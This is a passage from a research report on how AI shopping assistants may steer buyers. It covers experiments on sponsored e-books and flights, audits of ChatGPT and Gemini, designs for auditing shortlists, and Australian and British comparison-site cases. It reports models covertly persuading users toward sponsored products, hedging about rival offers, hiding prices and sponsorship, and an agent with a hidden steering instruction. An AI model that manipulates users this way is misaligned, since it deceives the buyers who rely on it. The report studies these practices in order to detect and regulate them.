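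To tell these buyers apart, researchers would have to ask them, before and after they see the assistant's answer, how likely they think it is that a better offer exists. No published study seems to have done this. Shoppers in the experiment on price beliefs described earlier reported what prices they expected, but they were not using an AI assistant.

The nearest evidence comes from *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), which reports a six-month experiment with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. The researchers randomly chose which of each user's most promising films the site could recommend. In regular surveys, they asked users how much they expected to like films they hadn't seen, and how sure they were.

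When a user was unsure about a film, a recommendation made her more certain and brought her expectation closer to the site's prediction. The average effect on beliefs across all the films was too small to detect. Recommendations also made people look for more information, raising the chance that a user would open a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%.

Aridor and colleagues found that watching a film changed what users expected of similar films, but recommending it to them did not. If shoppers react to an assistant in the same way, a shortlist will change their opinion of the products on it but have little or no effect on their opinion of other products.

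But there are good reasons to expect a stronger effect when people shop. A printer's price at one shop is evidence of what other shops charge for it, whereas a film recommendation predicts one person's taste for one film. An assistant may also give the impression that it has searched everywhere, which MovieLens had no reason to do. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) shows that researchers can collect people's expectations about untried items on a large scale. A natural next step would be to ask an assistant's users what they expect of the offers they haven't seen.

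## Can an assistant that is paid to favour some products change what people choose?

An assistant can change what people choose by arguing for the products it favours. In an experiment with about 2,000 readers, an AI assistant that only put sponsored books first had little effect on what they chose, but when it also argued for those books, most people chose a sponsored book. This steering worked through how the assistant described the books it showed. The experiment did not test whether leaving books out makes people stop looking. It also doesn't show whether companies use their assistants this way, and audits of ChatGPT and its rivals have not yet settled that.

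### Choosing an e-book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they would receive after the study. The catalogue had 5,495 real Kindle titles costing $3 to $10. A fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored. A computer picked the sponsored books at random, and most participants did not know that any were sponsored.

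One group used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. The others chatted with an assistant built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each search the assistant ran returned the five closest matches, one of them sponsored, and participants could swipe through its recommendations. There were four versions of the chat. In the first, the assistant put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the second, it was also instructed to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. The third added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In the fourth, the assistant was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

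| Version | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
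| Chat with concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Placement in the chat raised this slightly. The difference between chat and search could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Persuasion added another 34 percentage points, so it changed the choice of roughly one participant in three. The five models did not differ significantly.

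Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and detection accuracy is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias was scored as zero, and most people scored zero overall. In the ordinary persuasion version, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, so at least 39% chose a sponsored book without reporting bias.

### Did persuasion leave people worse off?

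After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had convinced participants, because people who had merely given in would have taken the dollar.

This is weak evidence that the persuasion was harmless. The sponsored books were a random selection from the search results, so they were on average about as suitable as the others, whereas a real sponsor may promote something worse or more expensive. Participants also made the decision before reading the book, with only the description that had persuaded them to go on. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulation of assistants that influence shoppers through the questions they ask, likewise describes the result only as the absence of a significant decline in one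 measured outcome.

The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the three persuasion versions, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

### How the assistant described the other books

The assistant wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and almost always praised the sponsored book more warmly. It rarely made outright false claims. It often added warnings about the unsponsored books or described them flatly, giving no reason to be interested in them.

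The strongest predictors of a participant choosing a sponsored book were hedging about the rival books and describing them flatly. If the assistant hedged about every rival book and no sponsored one, the participant's chance of choosing a sponsored book was about 21 percentage points higher than if it treated them alike. For flat descriptions, the difference was 19 points. The next strongest predictor, at 12 points, was linking the sponsored book to the participant's own tastes. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these techniques at random, so the assistant may have hedged more in conversations with people who were already easier to persuade.

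A flat description comes close to leaving a product out. The reader sees the book but learns nothing that might attract her, and the assistant has told her nothing false. However, a flat description lowers her opinion of a book on the screen, whereas the belief effect concerns offers she can't see.

The experiment could hardly have detected an effect on beliefs. No version varied which books the assistant left out. Participants had no second shop to visit, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up on the web. Participants could ask for more suggestions, but the three main outcomes did not include how long they kept searching.

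A test of omission would have needed to show every group the same best offer in the same neutral words, and vary only which other offers the assistant left out. One group would get an equally short list chosen at random, to separate the effect of how the offers were selected from the effect of seeing fewer of them. Participants would also need somewhere else to look, at some expense of time or money, and would be asked how likely they thought they were to find something better there. A product such as a printer would suit this test better than a novel.

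### The effect of a "Sponsored" label

The labels and the warning together lowered the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. This difference was not significant (p = 0.47), but labels may still help. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also imperfect because the unlabelled version ran in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with newly recruited participants.

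Even a 12-point fall would have left about half the participants choosing a sponsored book. The label didn't change how the assistant argued, and the assistant occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label but didn't take it into account when they judged the assistant's advice. This may also explain why detection accuracy was only 35.1% when the labels were clearly visible. A participant who thought an openly labelled promotion was fair might have answered that she saw no bias.

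Labels can also affect the company's reputation. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how AI companies combine advertising with subscriptions, cites an experiment in which users trusted the AI less when a product they were looking for was labelled as advertising, because the AI seemed less neutral. If both findings hold, a label could reduce trust in the company while doing little to protect buyers from a persuasive description. Companies would then have a reason to avoid labels, and a rule that relied on labels alone would achieve little.

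### Flights at twice the price

The models in the e-book experiment were explicitly told to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a weaker instruction. They gave 23 models the role of a travel site's booking assistant, with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at roughly half the price.

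Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When a customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one about 21% of the time.

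In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored one, they left out its price in about 21% of cases and failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65%. A model can therefore serve a sponsor by leaving things out, even without instructions to hide anything. Here, the models left out information about an offer they had shown, and the test had no human customers, so it could not measure any effect on buyers' beliefs.

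The travel blog View from the Wing objected in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the test shows only that models follow instructions, not that ChatGPT or its rivals steer their users. It added that a well-off traveller might reasonably prefer the more expensive airline. The test is not evidence that deployed products steer users, but its prompt left the decision to the model, and different models made very different choices. Instruction-following also can't explain the results when Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest. Most then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often above 90% of the time.

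### Repeating the test, with a request from the customer

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the two OpenAI models in 53.0%. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%, and only three of the twelve recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. So the tendency is common, but these results do not support the claim that most models favour the sponsor most of the time.

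The exact rates depend on how the answers are classified. Both teams used another AI model as a judge. When Maier and colleagues gave the open-weight models' answers to three different judges, the rates were 47%, 65% and 71%. Their first attempt at the replication produced a rate of 4.7% because they had given the judge too little space to finish its answer.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. So this model followed the hint to favour sponsors when the customer could afford the ticket, rather than weighing up the company's profit.

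Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the customer's message, to see whether she could protect herself.

| Request added by the customer | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
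| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The most effective request asked for a table and told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the instruction to pick the cheapest flight worked nearly as well without one, so it probably accounts for most of the benefit. That instruction helps a customer who wants the lowest price, but someone weighing several features can't give such a simple rule.

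The customer's request reduced sponsored recommendations more than the operator's instructions did. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer lowered the rate at which it recommended the sponsored flight from 45% to 26%. It never recommended that flight when the customer asked for the table and the cheapest flight.

A table is less useful against selective disclosure. In the test, the model had only two flights and the customer's message listed both, so a complete table was easy to produce. If an assistant finds forty flights and leaves out the cheapest, a table of the rest won't reveal the omission.

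### Favourites that nobody paid for

Models also favour some products when no sponsor is involved. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One product in each list had a well-known brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials.

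This preference was strong but easy to overcome. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would be chosen half the time if its rating were 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. Choosing the familiar brand is also a sensible way to break a tie between otherwise identical products, since only the known brand has a track record.

Sellers' product descriptions mattered more. When an invented brand added authoritative claims, such as a made-up clinical trial, it beat the known brand 73% of the time. Warnings about limited stock worked only 12% of the time. If all nine invented brands made authoritative claims, the models chose the known brand 94% of the time. A seller can therefore influence an assistant's recommendation without paying the company that runs it, and possibly without that company knowing.

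An assistant's preferences can also affect which products it finds, even when nobody has paid for those preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that models prefer some sources over others, sometimes regardless of the content, and that telling them not to doesn't remove the preference. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) extends this research to agents that search the web and build their own lists of candidates. If an agent tends to pass over an unfamiliar shop, a buyer may never see that shop's lower price, even though nobody meant to hide it.

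These preferences make paid steering harder to recognize. A well-known brand that advertises heavily might appear in many answers because it paid to be there or because the model would have picked it anyway.

### What audits of deployed assistants have found

Researchers wrote the assistants' instructions in the steering experiments. Deployed assistants have their own instructions, search systems and page designs, and companies publish few details about them. The experiments also used older models than the ones companies now offer.

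*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers submitted 117 product questions written by real users, three times each, from the Netherlands and without logging in. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It also called a product the best in 73% of answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

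The e-book experiment is a reason to pay attention to such wording, but the audit did not test whether payments affected the answers. ChatGPT might use the same confident tone for every product it recommends.

A single answer is little evidence of whether an assistant favours an advertiser's product, because the product could easily appear in one answer and be missing from the next by chance. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only about 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The overlap was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the comparison counted two spellings of a product's name as different products.

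In another audit, Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, citing the same audit, report that ads appeared most often with requests for product recommendations, in 10% to 14% of sessions. These findings don't show whether the answers above the ads favour the advertisers.

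The public mostly has to rely on assurances like OpenAI's for that. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collects similar statements from other companies. Microsoft describes the ads in Copilot as separate from its answers, and Anthropic says that Claude won't carry ads and that advertisers won't influence its responses. Google can show ads above or below its AI Overviews and, in some markets, inside them. None of the audits described here found an assistant that promotes sponsored products the way the one in the e-book experiment did, but they weren't designed to look for this.

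Testing a model through its API, the access that companies sell to software developers, can't replace testing the public version. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question both ways less than a second apart, the two ChatGPT answers shared only 12% of their source websites on average. The API does offer a rare view of what an assistant finds before it answers. A ChatGPT search returned an average of 37 web pages, of which the answer cited about three. But some of the uncited pages may still have influenced the answer, and the API lists pages rather than individual products. Since the public version cites mostly different websites, a shopper also can't use the API's list to find out which offers ChatGPT left out of her own answer.

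## How could one show that an assistant is exploiting the effect?

To show that an assistant exploits the belief effect, one would have to establish that its shortlists change what users expect to find elsewhere, that somebody chose the shortlists for that reason, and that users are worse off as a result. Each claim can be true without the others. A site that drops its most expensive offers to fit a phone screen changes users' beliefs, though nobody intended it to. A company can also try to discourage searching and fail, just as the Interval method failed when Hajaj and colleagues tested it on people. A user who stops early loses nothing if another search would have cost her more than it saved.

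Different people hold the evidence for each claim.

| Claim | What would establish it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| The shortlist changes beliefs | What users expect to find elsewhere after seeing randomly assigned lists | Apparently nobody yet, but researchers could collect it |
| Somebody chose the shortlist for that reason | Design documents, records of the company's own experiments, or shortlists that change when a user seems likely to leave | The company, although outsiders can test for changing shortlists |
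| Users lose by it | What users paid, what they could have paid elsewhere and what it would have cost them to find out | The company knows which offers it left out, and other shops know their own prices |

### Comparing a shortlist with the alternatives

An investigator can use an assistant's records of the candidate set and shortlist for each request. She calculates the shortlist's critical cost (the saving a buyer would expect from one more query) and compares it with that of every other list of the same length that includes the best offer. She keeps the length and the best offer fixed because each affects the buyer's decision to stop searching. If the assistant ignores critical cost, its shortlists should rank high for some requests and low for others, so a pattern of shortlists that nearly always have the lowest critical cost available would need explaining.

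In the seven-price example, with offers from $100 to $160, the site showed the three cheapest. It could have shown any of 15 three-price lists that included the $100 offer. The table gives the critical cost for some of these lists when the buyer expects one new price, under two assumptions about how she forms her beliefs.

| Prices shown | She fits one normal curve to the prices | She places a bell curve of fixed width over each price |
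|---|---|---|
| $100, $110, $120 | $0.44 | $1.64 |
| $100, $120, $130 | $0.53 | $1.36 |
| $100, $150, $160 | $0.97 | $1.33 |
| $100, $110, $160 | $2.69 | $1.61 |
| All seven | $0.59 | $0.70 |

If the buyer fits a normal curve, the three cheapest offers give the lowest critical cost of all 15 lists. They still do if she divides by n − 1 when estimating the spread, or expects 18 new prices. A site that picked one of the 15 lists at random would pick this one once in 15 times. It would pick the list with the lowest critical cost for all of three separate requests of this kind only once in 3,375 times.

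But a site with the innocent rule "show the three cheapest" would choose it every time. The comparison can rule out a random choice, but it can't show whether the site is trying to discourage its visitors or just assumes they like low prices.

The investigator can learn more from requests for which the two rules produce different lists. Suppose the $130 offer were priced at $120 instead, so that two offers cost $120. The innocent rule still shows $100, $110 and $120, with a critical cost of 44 cents. A program that minimizes the critical cost of a three-price list would skip the $110 offer and show $100 and both $120 offers, which lowers the critical cost to 34 cents. If the program could also choose the list's length, it would show all four offers, which lowers it to 24 cents. So a site that often hides its second-cheapest offer, or lengthens its list just when prices are close together,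 is not following the innocent rule. It may still have another reason, such as poor reviews of the seller it skipped.

A more serious weakness is that a company accused on the basis of one calculation could defend itself with another. In the right-hand column of the table, the bell curves always have a standard deviation of $10, so a tight cluster of prices no longer makes the buyer think that prices vary little. The three cheapest offers now have the *highest* critical cost of the 15 lists, and the full list would discourage her more than any of the 15.

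*Rule of Thumb* (2026) re-examines an audit of Amazon in which the news organization The Markup trained a stand-in model to predict Amazon's product rankings and then studied what drove its predictions. A critic can choose a different stand-in and get a different explanation, or attribute any finding to the stand-in instead of Amazon. The subset comparison has the same problem because its simulated buyer is a stand-in, so the investigator needs evidence of how real buyers form their beliefs.

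The comparison also covers only the offers the assistant found. If the assistant never searched the cheaper shops, its shortlist can pass the test while leaving out the offers that mattered most. When buyers care about more than price, the investigator must first decide which offer was best.

### What would prove intent

A design document instructing engineers to make rivals look unpromising would prove intent, but a company could produce lists that discourage buyers from looking elsewhere without anyone thinking about buyers' beliefs. It might test several ways of choosing a shortlist on randomly selected users and keep the one that leads the fewest users to visit other shops. If shortlists with tightly clustered low prices have that effect, the company will end up using them.

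Records of such tests would show that the company chose its lists based on how they affected the number of people who left. That alone wouldn't prove exploitation, because people also stay when the offers are good. The evidence would be stronger if the winning version led fewer people to leave but raised the prices buyers paid, or if the company rejected a version with better offers because more people left after seeing it.

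Outsiders can't read these records, but they can check whether the shortlist changes with how likely a user is to leave. An auditor could send the same request from two matching accounts, adding to one request, "I'm going to check a few other shops as well." If the assistant's rule were to show the three cheapest offers, the added sentence wouldn't change the shortlist.

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) uses similar reasoning to test whether Amazon favours itself in search results. It compares how visible a product is when Amazon is the featured seller with how visible it is when another company is. Since the product stays the same, differences between products can't explain the result. A second test compares Amazon's own brands with similar products from other sellers, and has to adjust for everything else that might make one product easier to find than another.

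A changed shortlist could still have a helpful purpose, because someone who says she is comparing shops may want a wider selection. A helpful assistant would then show her more offers, or more varied ones. If the assistant found the same offers for her and for the user who seemed ready to buy, but showed her prices that were closer together, the difference would be hard to explain as a service to her.

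### An experiment with users

Asking users whether the assistant influenced them isn't enough to find out whether a shortlist changes beliefs. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 50 data professionals spent about an hour on an analysis with an AI agent. At four points they had to choose between two defensible methods, and the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for one of them, picked at random. They chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. The researchers could measure the agent's influence because they had randomized which method it argued for.

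An experiment on shortlists could randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would see every offer for a printer, and the second would see only the shortlist. The third would see the shortlist with a coverage statement, which says how much of the market the assistant searched and how many offers it left out. As in the test of omission outlined after the e-book experiment, the fourth would see an equally short list containing the best offer and a random selection of the others, and the best offer and the wording would be the same for all groups.

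The researchers would then ask what participants expect from the next shop. Asking only how likely they are to find a lower price would be a mistake, because the shortlist in the seven-price example *raises* the buyer's estimate of that chance yet makes her less willing to search. Each participant could distribute 20 tokens among price ranges to show where she thinks the lowest new price will fall, and earn more the closer she gets. The researchers could then calculate her critical cost from her own answer, without assuming a normal curve or any other.

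Next, participants could pay for another search. The fixed 8-cent bonus in the original study shows only whether participants valued another search at more or less than 8 cents. Researchers could learn more by asking each participant the most she would pay and then drawing a fee at random. She would pay the fee and see the new offers only if the fee was no higher than her limit. She couldn't gain by naming a false limit, because her answer would affect whether she searches but not the size of the fee.

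If the shortlist lowers both the saving people expect and the amount they will pay, compared with the full list and the random short list, then the choice of offers has changed their beliefs and their behaviour. If they will pay less but expect the same saving, the list must have discouraged them in some other way, perhaps by making the assistant look more thorough. The coverage statement could raise the saving people expect by reminding them that prices vary more than the list suggests, or lower it by reassuring them that the hidden offers were all more expensive.

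The researchers know what the next shop charges, so they can also calculate what people lost by stopping. In the seven-price example, the loss was about 9 cents. The calculation should include people who gained by stopping, because seeing a full list can lead someone to search when it isn't worth the fee.

Detecting such small differences requires a large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who stop searching, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, several times as many as in the original study. Half of the participants should make their decision about searching before they answer the questions about beliefs, because a question about unseen offers might draw attention to them, just as Enke's one-line hint made people pay more attention to missing numbers.

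### From the laboratory to a real assistant

Such an experiment would show how a kind of shortlist affects people, but not whether any company uses it. Researchers could partly address this by testing shortlists collected from a real assistant. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) did something similar for online shops. It examined where Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart place advertisements for their own brands, then used a mock shop with Mechanical Turk workers to test whether this placement nudges customers.

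Researchers can also change what people see while they do their own shopping. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, used a browser extension to hide Amazon's own brands from shoppers on Amazon.com. Their plan included a wish-list task and eight weeks of tracking. Without the Amazon brands, people chose similar products, and they neither searched more nor shopped more at other retailers. Even so, Farronato and colleagues estimate that removing the brands would reduce consumer welfare by 5.5%, because some people prefer them. Leaving out products can therefore hurt buyers without changing how much they search, and a loss is not by itself evidence of a belief effect. (Fradkin has worked at Amazon since August 2025, but Farronato and colleagues state that they completed the research before then.)

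*Self-Preferencing and Consumer Choice* describes the extension, Webmunk, as open source. A similar extension could remove offers from an assistant's answer or add a coverage statement to it. It couldn't restore offers that the assistant found but never sent to the user's browser, so a comparison with the full list would still need the company's help.

### What outsiders can audit

*Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) cites a list of five kinds of audit. Auditors can inspect the code, ask users what they did, query a service repeatedly and record the results, run programs that impersonate users, or recruit real users as testers. The last four can be done without the company's cooperation, but they reveal only what users see and do. The company holds the information about which options the assistant chose from and why it chose the ones it showed.

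Even with complete records, people could still disagree about what they show. Dash and colleagues point out that there may be no neutral design to compare a platform with. A marketplace that seems to push its own products may be discriminating against rivals or responding to customers who like those products.

Auditors can get around the missing candidate set by supplying their own. Chu and Hou gave models lists of products in 14,395 trials and measured what determined the ranking. Price, rating and reviews accounted for 82.4% of the variation, position in the list for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a model asked to pick three offers tends to choose ones with similar prices. This would cover only the model, without the search system and instructions that a company adds to it.

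Exploitation is also harder to show because assistants can give different answers to identical requests. In December 2026 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, published a working paper on the competition risks of AI agents. According to *KI als Einkaufsberater* (Nicolas, 2026), the authority expects this variation to make systematic self-preferencing hard to prove in some cases. The authority also warns that assistants often show a small, personalized selection, and that users can see little of why some products are included and others are not. The German central bank likewise notes in *Agentic Payments* (Bundesbank, 2026) that the decisions of AI agents that handle payments are not always reproducible.

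Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's recommendations differed about as much from one repetition to the next as from those in Google's AI Overviews. But a company that favours some lists will still show them more often, and an auditor can detect this by counting how often each list appears. If an assistant showed the most discouraging list to 60% of users who seem about to leave and 40% of the others, an auditor would need about 97 requests for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

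Audits often repeat each request too few times. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) simulated audits of brand recommendations and found that repeating a single request five times would detect even a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time, while 15 to 25 repetitions would detect it about 80% of the time. An audit that covers many different questions needs fewer repetitions of each. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on this method, and had to withdraw some results in the paper's first version because they came from synthetic data. Auditors would therefore do better to run a pilot to choose the number of repetitions than to rely on these figures.

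The company can use the same variation as an unplanned experiment. If two users send the same request in the same circumstances and get different shortlists by chance, the company can use its logs to compare how many people left after each list. An investigator with access to the logs could do this too, provided that the lists differed by chance and not because of information the assistant had about the users.

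Personalization makes that hard to establish and limits what outsiders can learn from test accounts. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* used sessions with no chat history, and suggests that future studies recruit consumers who send requests from their own accounts. Volunteers differ in many ways, so an auditor would want each of them to send both versions of a request. But if the assistant has a memory, the first version may influence its answer to the second. The auditor can have half of the volunteers send the versions in the opposite order, or compare only each volunteer's first request and recruit more people.

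None of this lets an outsider see the candidate set. That requires the company to cooperate or an authority to use its legal powers, and the records have to exist. To run the subset comparison, an investigator needs every offer the assistant found for a request, the offers it displayed, and whatever it had inferred about the user's likelihood of leaving. A company that saves only the final answer can't supply all of this, even if it wants to show that it did nothing wrong.

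## What happened when regulators dealt with comparison sites that left offers out?

Courts and regulators have objected mainly to what comparison sites claimed or implied about their lists, and only occasionally to the choice of offers itself. Two Australian cases ended in penalties because the sites gave users a false impression of what they were seeing. Britain's energy regulator did bar the sites it accredited from hiding tariffs by default, but dropped the rule within about three years because the competition authority thought the rule was weakening competition. The United States banned biased flight displays in 1984 and lifted the ban twenty years later. None of these authorities had to prove an effect on shoppers' beliefs, so the cases are better evidence of what regulators can act on than of how shoppers think.

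### A false claim to compare every plan

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the comparison site iSelect, which told visitors between November 2016 and December 2018 that it would compare every electricity plan its partner retailers offered in their area and recommend the most suitable or competitive one. But iSelect's contracts limited how many plans each retailer could upload, as the ACCC explains in *iSelect to pay $8.5 million for misleading consumers comparing energy plans*. Some plans were also cheaper through iSelect's call centre than on its website.

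In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v iSelect Limited* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia ordered iSelect to pay A$8.5 million. Of this, A$7.3 million was for the claim about comparing plans, and the rest was for a coding error that made some plans look cheaper than they were. iSelect admitted both breaches and proposed the penalty jointly with the Commission, so the court did not have to settle a dispute about the law.

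iSelect broke the law by falsely claiming that its comparison was complete. Its website had disclaimers, but they were on separate pages that users could reach only through links at the bottom. Justice Moshinsky was particularly troubled by the line "Find the most competitive rates from our range of electricity providers", because iSelect knew that its own call centre sometimes had cheaper rates.

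Only the call-centre plans fit the definition of selective disclosure, because iSelect did not know all the prices its partners charged elsewhere. But users who believed the claim had no reason to check the partner retailers' own websites, regardless of which plans the page showed. About 38% of the people who compared plans may have been eligible for a cheaper plan that a partner retailer sold outside iSelect, though the court could not tell how many of them had relied on the claim.

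iSelect's gross profit on sales to that 38% was an estimated A$3.9 million, so the penalty for the claim was nearly twice as large. The company also had to display a prominent link to a corrective notice for 120 days. The order did not require it to list more plans, and nobody had to measure whether its users went on to compare more widely.

### Highlighting the offers that paid more

Trivago compares hotel prices from online booking sites, which pay it a fee for each click on their offers. The Australian case against it covers December 2016 to September 2019, when Trivago highlighted one offer for each hotel in large green type, showed three others in smaller type and put the rest behind a "More Deals" button. It left out any offer whose fee was below a minimum, and the fee also strongly influenced which offer it highlighted. In 66.8% of listings, the highlighted offer was not the cheapest.

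The liability judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) comes close to treating an omission as unlawful. Trivago had promised in its television advertisements to find people the best price. Justice Moshinsky held that leaving out the low-fee offers was enough by itself to make this promise misleading, because the cheapest offer sometimes did not appear at all. But the omission mattered because of the promise. Trivago kept filtering out offers after the television campaign ended in July 2018, but the judge was not satisfied that it was still leading users to believe its comparison was impartial.

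A company can also make a claim through page design. The judge found that the large green type implied the highlighted offer was the cheapest or better in some other way, and this part of the case succeeded for the whole period. Trivago had added notices that appeared when a user moved the cursor over certain parts of the page. They mentioned "compensation" from booking sites but did not make clear how much it influenced the choice of offer.

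From December 2017, the "More Deals" button also showed the lowest price among the offers behind it. The judge thought many users would overlook this small figure, and that others would notice it but assume the highlighted offer was better in some other way. So an accurate disclosure on the same page was not enough to correct the impression the design gave.

Trivago also placed a higher price in red above the highlighted one, often for a better room in the same hotel. This made the highlighted offer look like a saving, whereas in the printer example the buyer inferred from an expensive offer that prices varied widely, and looked elsewhere.

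The court accepted evidence from Professor Slonim, a behavioural economist, about why people stop searching. In his opinion, most people who face too many options take the first acceptable one. They may doubt their ability to find a better deal, expect the search to take too long, or believe that no better deal exists. The last reason is a belief about unseen offers, but Slonim relied on general research rather than measurements of what Trivago's users believed.

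The penalty judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), gives figures for the Australian website over the whole period.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clicks through to booking sites | About 111 million |
| Clicks on the highlighted offer | About 104 million (93%) |
| Clicks on a highlighted offer that was not the cheapest | About 57 million |
| Extra fees from those clicks, compared with clicks on the cheapest offer | A$53–58 million |
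| Estimated extra cost to people who booked | A$37 million, or A$30 million after refunds for cancellations |
| Penalty | A$44.7 million |

Where Trivago could track bookings, about 3% of clicks led to one. This implies that people who booked a highlighted offer that wasn't the cheapest paid roughly A$22 more on average. If the cheaper offer was behind the "More Deals" button, they could have seen it with one click, so the effort of looking hardly explains why they missed it. Some may have preferred the highlighted offer because it included breakfast or free cancellation. Either way, Trivago mainly steered users between available offers, and the figures don't show whether users also gave up on other comparison sites.

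Trivago had argued for a penalty of at most A$15 million, and the ACCC for at least A$90 million. The final amount was less than the extra fees, but more than six times Trivago's net income from its Australian platform from 2017 to 2019, because the company had spent most of its revenue on advertising. (In *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, the ACCC describes A$58 million as the total fees from clicks on offers that weren't the cheapest. The judgment puts that total at about A$92 million.)

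Trivago had already lost an appeal on liability in November 2020 (*Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*). The penalty judgment also banned Trivago for five years from presenting a highlighted offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it wasn't. Trivago could still leave out booking sites that paid too little, as long as it made no false claim about the offers it highlighted.

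### Energy tariffs that paid no commission

In Britain, the dispute was about energy comparison sites leaving offers out. The sites commonly earned £15 to £35 per fuel when someone switched supplier through them, according to *Appendix 8.3* of the energy market investigation by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They earned nothing if a user saw a tariff on the site and then went directly to a supplier that paid no commission.

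The energy regulator Ofgem's Confidence Code had allowed comparison sites to take users straight to the tariffs that paid commission, as WiredGov's *Ofgem strengthens Confidence Code for price comparison websites* explains. In January 2015, Ofgem banned that default. From the end of March, accredited sites had to show every available tariff unless users actively chose to see only those they could switch to through the site. The code was voluntary, but sites could not easily ignore it because the six largest suppliers normally required them to sign up.

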